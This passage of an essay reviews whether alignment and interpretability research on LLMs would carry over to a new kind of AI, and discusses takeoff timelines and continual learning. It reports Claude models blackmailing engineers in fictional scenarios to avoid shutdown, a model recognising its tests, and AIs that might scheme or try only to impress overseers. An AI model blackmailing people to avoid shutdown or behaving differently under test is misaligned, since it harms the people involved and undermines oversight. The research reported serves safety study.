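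Paulo and colleagues didn't study circuits, the detailed mechanisms by which a network computes a particular answer. These depend more on how the network is built. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review later attempts and find that researchers have adapted several methods, including some for studying circuits, to other architectures "with varying success". *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), for instance, searches a recurrent model for a mechanism that researchers first identified in a transformer.

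Existing methods are harder to carry over to diffusion language models, which fill in several positions of a text at a time and refine them in repeated passes. Many interpretability methods treat the next word as the sign of what a model is about to do, but a diffusion model has no single next word. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for studying transformers, to diffusion models, but Barez and colleagues say that researchers still understand little of how these models work inside.

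Much smaller changes, which don't amount to a new paradigm, can also make existing methods harder to use. Many current LLMs contain "mixture-of-experts" layers, where a router sends each piece of the text to a few of the layer's many small subnetworks (sometimes more than 256). Researchers often test what a part of a model does by altering its activity and watching the result. In these models, the alteration may also send the text to different subnetworks in later layers, which makes it hard to tell whether the result came from the alteration itself or from the change in routing.

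Ideas seem to carry over better than tools. Barez and colleagues note that the study of circuits began with image-recognition networks, and that sparse autoencoders grew out of 1990s work on sparse coding. In both cases researchers kept the idea but had to rebuild most of the tools for transformers.

All of this evidence is about architecture, which is not what worries Byrnes. Mamba and the diffusion language models learned by predicting human text, just as transformers do, so any similarity inside them could come from the text. Evidence from an AI that learned from reward alone would be more relevant, and there is a little. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes on DeepMind's chess program, which was trained without human games, and found that its network represented many concepts that human players use. This gives some support to the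 idea of shared representations. But chess has fixed rules and a known goal, and finding a concept like "king safety" in a network does not show that the same methods could identify an agent's goals.

### How far does alignment carry over from one LLM to another?

Even within one model, alignment training doesn't always carry over from one context to another. Lindsey writes that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

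Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the most detailed account of what makes the difference. They were trying to stop Anthropic's Claude 4 models from blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, which the models sometimes did in fictional scenarios. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been ordinary chat, while the scenarios gave them tools and let them act. The researchers concluded that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably in large part from science fiction.

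The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in scenarios very similar to the tests. Misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% when they used more of this data, 85 million tokens in all. They then tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These looked much less like the tests, yet 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct as much as the 85 million had, and the resulting model also did better on a separate audit. This result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misconduct was 19%.

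Alignment training carried over a considerable distance here, from giving advice to taking action, which is evidence against the view that it only suppresses the behaviour someone tested. But the explanation relies heavily on pretraining. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They think the training changed the model's predictions about what an AI is like. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An AI that had never learned to play characters from text would have no such predictions to change.

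Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on earlier training. After pretraining but before alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing the values a developer wanted. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. If the same alignment training can affect two LLMs differently, its results on LLMs are a poor guide to how it would affect an AI with no pretraining.

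*Teaching Claude Why* warns that when an AI is trained on scenarios like those in a test, its good results on that test may not carry over to other situations. This should hold for any AI that people train and then test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its tests, and the model's rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 also recognised Anthropic's tests, possibly in part because it had practised on imitations of them.

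Fixes can carry over to somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, on audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is more relevant to the worry that future AI will be more capable than to the worry that it will be designed differently. Even 4.7 times is a modest step, since GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Public benchmarks could already measure all ten problems, so the results don't cover misconduct that a model manages to hide.

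## Would there be time, and could LLMs help?

Even if much of today's research doesn't carry over to a new kind of AI, researchers might still be able to align it if they had years to study it before it became dangerous, or if LLMs could do much of the work.

### When might a new paradigm arrive?

People who think that LLMs can never become AGI often conclude that AGI is too far away to worry about. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, answers that the next paradigm may not take long. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he expects about nine more years before an equally important advance.

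We can make the rule exact if we assume that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the period when transformers dominate. If they have dominated for a years so far, the chance that they will last at least t more is a/(a + t), because the a years must then be no more than that fraction of the total. With a = 9, the chance is a half when t is nine years, so the median wait for a successor is nine years. The chance is three quarters when t is three years, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He points out that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

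This calculation uses only the age of the current paradigm, which depends on where one starts counting. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, which would give a median wait of 59 years, and the chain-of-thought models of 2024, which would give two. So the answer depends on how deep a change AGI needs, which is what people disagree about. The rule gives the chance that some new paradigm arrives, but that paradigm might not lead to AGI either. Alexander expects the growing number of AI researchers to shorten the wait, but he thinks the big labs won't risk a new paradigm while scaling up LLMs still works. If he is right about that, the date depends more on when LLMs stop improving than on how old they are.

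Alexander's rule, applied to transformers, gives a 36% chance of a successor within five years, a 38% chance in the 5 to 25 years that Byrnes guesses for ASI, and a 26% chance after that. Byrnes is more confident than this in the middle range. He doubts anyone will succeed within five years because of where he thinks the research stands, but he doesn't rule it out, since GPT-4 came only five years after the first LLMs. He also says nobody knows when the next paradigm will come.

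His reason for expecting one at all has become harder to test. He used to say that LLMs would plateau. In June 2026 he withdrew the word and compared LLMs to chess engines. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but none has become any better at things other than chess. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some tasks but always be bad at others that AGI requires. His example is founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A commenter objected that almost no human could do that, and he replied that it was an example, not a definition. He has never published a full case that LLMs can't reach superintelligence and doesn't plan to. Rising benchmark scores therefore don't refute him, and it is hard to say what would, other than an LLM building such a company.

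Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, agrees that scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough, but thinks superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all. Alexander's estimate is only for a single large advance. If AGI needs several, one after another, the wait could be much longer.

### How much warning would there be?

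Byrnes expects there to be very little time. Because LLMs can already do a lot, he thinks a new paradigm will attract little attention until it can do things they can't. Once it looks impressive, he guesses that it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become ASI. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, puts that gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the new paradigm would take at most about two years to go from looking irrelevant to AGI to becoming ASI, and says that most of that progress might happen in a single training run.

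He bases this on the brain. The cortex consists of roughly the same circuit repeated about 100 million times, and a genome of only 25,000 genes has to hold the plans for the whole brain and the rest of the body. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which people could discover and then improve quickly. He also thinks it would run on very little hardware. He guesses that training a human-level AI would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

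Byrnes challenges people who expect slower progress to name a bottleneck that would let an AI do impressive work but still keep it from becoming ASI after hundreds of person-years of effort. He can't think of one. If he is right, people would have to work out how to align and test the new AI while it was still an obscure research topic.

Greenblatt replies that efficiency would be the bottleneck. To match top experts, the first good version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, though it might already beat those experts at some tasks. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research. He also doesn't think a simple core implies quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs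 work, yet they took many years to develop.

Another commenter argued that evolution can only make small changes that are each useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm must have worked. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but a person who takes a modern one apart and copies the pieces may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

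Byrnes doubts that developers would gain anything by building LLMs into early versions of the new AI, as Greenblatt expects them to. He imagines giving a person a module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same context, and thinks it would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replies that LLMs get more than repetition from human data, because training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other things. Greenblatt seems to have the easier case, because he only needs developers to find some use for LLMs, and they would have a strong commercial reason to look for one.

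Byrnes and Greenblatt both use the example of Go. Byrnes says that it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and very little more to make it strongly superhuman. Greenblatt tries to estimate how much more. He measures skill in standard deviations among human players, and estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. If a tenfold increase in compute adds s standard deviations, closing the gap takes 10^(5.5/s) times as much compute.

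| Standard deviations gained per tenfold compute | Extra compute needed to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times |
| 2 | 560 times |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt himself summarizes the first two rows as "30x to 300x". The last row uses the slower gains he expects in practice when AIs are matching top humans. He didn't apply that rate to the whole gap, and it might not hold for all of it.

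How long it would take to increase training compute 38,000 times depends on how much the first human-level AI needs. If Byrnes is right that it needs a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, then 38,000 times as much is only 38 times what GPT-4 took, and companies that have built data centres for LLMs could quickly supply that. If the first human-level version already fills the largest data centres, developers would have to spend years making more chips or better algorithms. So the Go figures don't settle the argument, which depends on how efficient the first versions are. One of Greenblatt's examples also fits Byrnes's view. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat better than the best, though Greenblatt warns that comparisons within a run can make progress look faster than it is.

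The difference in calendar time may be smaller than it appears from the argument. A commenter who defended a slower takeoff expected it to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of nearer a decade. Byrnes's upper limit is two years, so the estimates overlap. The two scenarios differ more in what people could do with the time. In Greenblatt's version they could study weaker AIs of the new kind, some of them already in use, while in Byrnes's they might not know which research group to watch.

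### Could LLMs do the alignment work?

A short warning would be less of a problem if LLMs could do decades of research in that time. Greenblatt says the number of human researchers is currently the main limit on safety research. AIs that could plan and run experiments would remove that limit, and they could start on a new paradigm as soon as anyone had a small version of it. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested have already devised fixes for ten known problems in LLMs. People would need to trust the LLMs' results, so even someone who thinks the real danger is a different kind of AI has a reason to align LLMs.

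The possibility that LLMs could help is a weaker reason to study the ones available now, since the LLMs that did this work would be much more capable. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, Greenblatt considers the argument that safety research is less valuable today because current models are much weaker than the ones people worry about. He calls it "mostly right", but thinks that models like today's may still be useful later. Developers may want to oversee stronger models with ones they trust not to scheme, and those trusted models might be no more capable than current ones.

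He also expects automated researchers to do many of their experiments on weak models, because compute would become scarce once labour was plentiful. In his example, an experiment takes a million runs of a large model, and the AI researcher uses only 1,000 runs to set it up. If the researcher instead used 10,000 runs to find an equally good experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute, the total compute would fall by a factor of about 50. Methods that have a principled reason to work at any scale would then be especially valuable, because researchers could develop them on small models.

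Byrnes's first reply is that LLMs won't be good enough. He thinks they will help researchers the way PyTorch, a code library for building neural networks, already does, but will always be worse than people at inventing new paradigms. He expects humans to find the next one.

His second reply applies regardless of what LLMs can do. He says the world already has plenty of very capable humans who could be making RL agents safe, but the vast majority aren't interested. He guesses that perhaps 1,000 times more money and effort goes into making them more powerful. He has called for a field of research on designing reward functions, and he sees no reason it would be less neglected if LLMs did the research.

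This second reply is stronger. Suppose LLMs made all AI research ten times faster. The new paradigm would arrive in a tenth of the time, and researchers would have done no more safety work by then than without LLMs. LLMs would improve matters only if they sped up safety research more than the search for the new paradigm, or if developers devoted a larger share of LLMs' work to safety than human researchers devote of their own work now. Developers could choose to do the latter, and reassigning a million copies of a model might be easier than persuading thousands of scientists to change fields, but somebody would have to make that choice before the new paradigm looked important.

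Byrnes is even less hopeful about getting the new kind of AI to align itself. He thinks that by the time it could do useful alignment research, inventing ASI would be much easier for it. An AI that didn't care about the problem might also try only to impress people, who have often found mistaken alignment ideas impressive.

### What AI research looked like in late 2026

In 2025 Byrnes answered the objection that if a much more powerful paradigm existed, someone would have found it by now. He compared finding one to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize. He thought that even billions of dollars might not have been enough, and that the proof could still turn out to be elegant and simple.

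In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that the attempt had led to a different result about prime numbers after "some encouraging prompts". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (2026) said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the computer-checkable proof is 17.4 million lines long. Byrnes had chosen the problem the year before as one that might resist any amount of money and effort.

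His broader point still holds, since something can stay undiscovered for a long time and then turn up suddenly. But the proof suggests that LLMs can help more than his comparison of them to PyTorch implies. Early in 2026 he told an interviewer that LLMs struggle more the further a task is from their training data, yet no one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to imitate.

People still did a lot of the work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, guided the models for months. Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, doubts that they could have done it alone and says the result doesn't mean AGI has arrived. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that humans still set the agenda and supply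 the initial strategies. But it describes a 16-year-old student solving combinatorics problems with an AI pipeline run from a laptop, so not every result needed an expert like Alpöge.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a program can check each step of a proof. A new learning algorithm is harder to specify, but researchers can at least train it and see whether it performs better. They have no comparable test for whether a reward function will still make an AI care about people once it is powerful enough to escape correction. The successes of 2026 are therefore better evidence that LLMs could help find a new paradigm than that they could help align it, though their supporters hope for both.

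Evidence from inside the labs is similar. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. In November METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the company's base models' error in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. AI's contribution to research could explain some of this speedup, as could better ideas from people. Either way, LLMs are getting better at what they already do, and Byrnes could compare this to another new version of Stockfish.

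Byrnes does not seem to have changed his mind. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), published two weeks after the Riemann proof, he says that the main threat he works on is the same as in 2019. He still believes that the brain's learning algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful.

### Progress on continual learning

Continual learning is one of the abilities that LLMs most obviously lack, and work on it gives some idea of how a new paradigm might arrive. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains why continual learning is difficult. A network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so training it on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore freeze the weights when they release a model. They work around the problem by letting the model search a database, letting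 it process up to two million tokens at a time, or adding small sets of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones.

Google's researchers have tried changing the design itself. Their Titans architecture attaches a small memory module to a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, borrows from how fast and slow brain waves coordinate different brain regions. Some layers change immediately in response to new information, while others change slowly and preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But the versions tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't show whether HOPE could learn new skills in the real world. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer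 that the method was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less.

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought it would take more than a few years. Lambert thought developers might not need to solve it, because larger models with more context would eventually appear to learn as people do.

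This work has developed more as Greenblatt expected than as Byrnes did. Researchers took an idea from the brain and published weak versions of it, including one designed to work alongside an ordinary frozen model. Safety researchers can already study how such systems change after release. Byrnes could fairly answer that these systems still learn mainly from human text, and that nobody has yet published the algorithm he fears.
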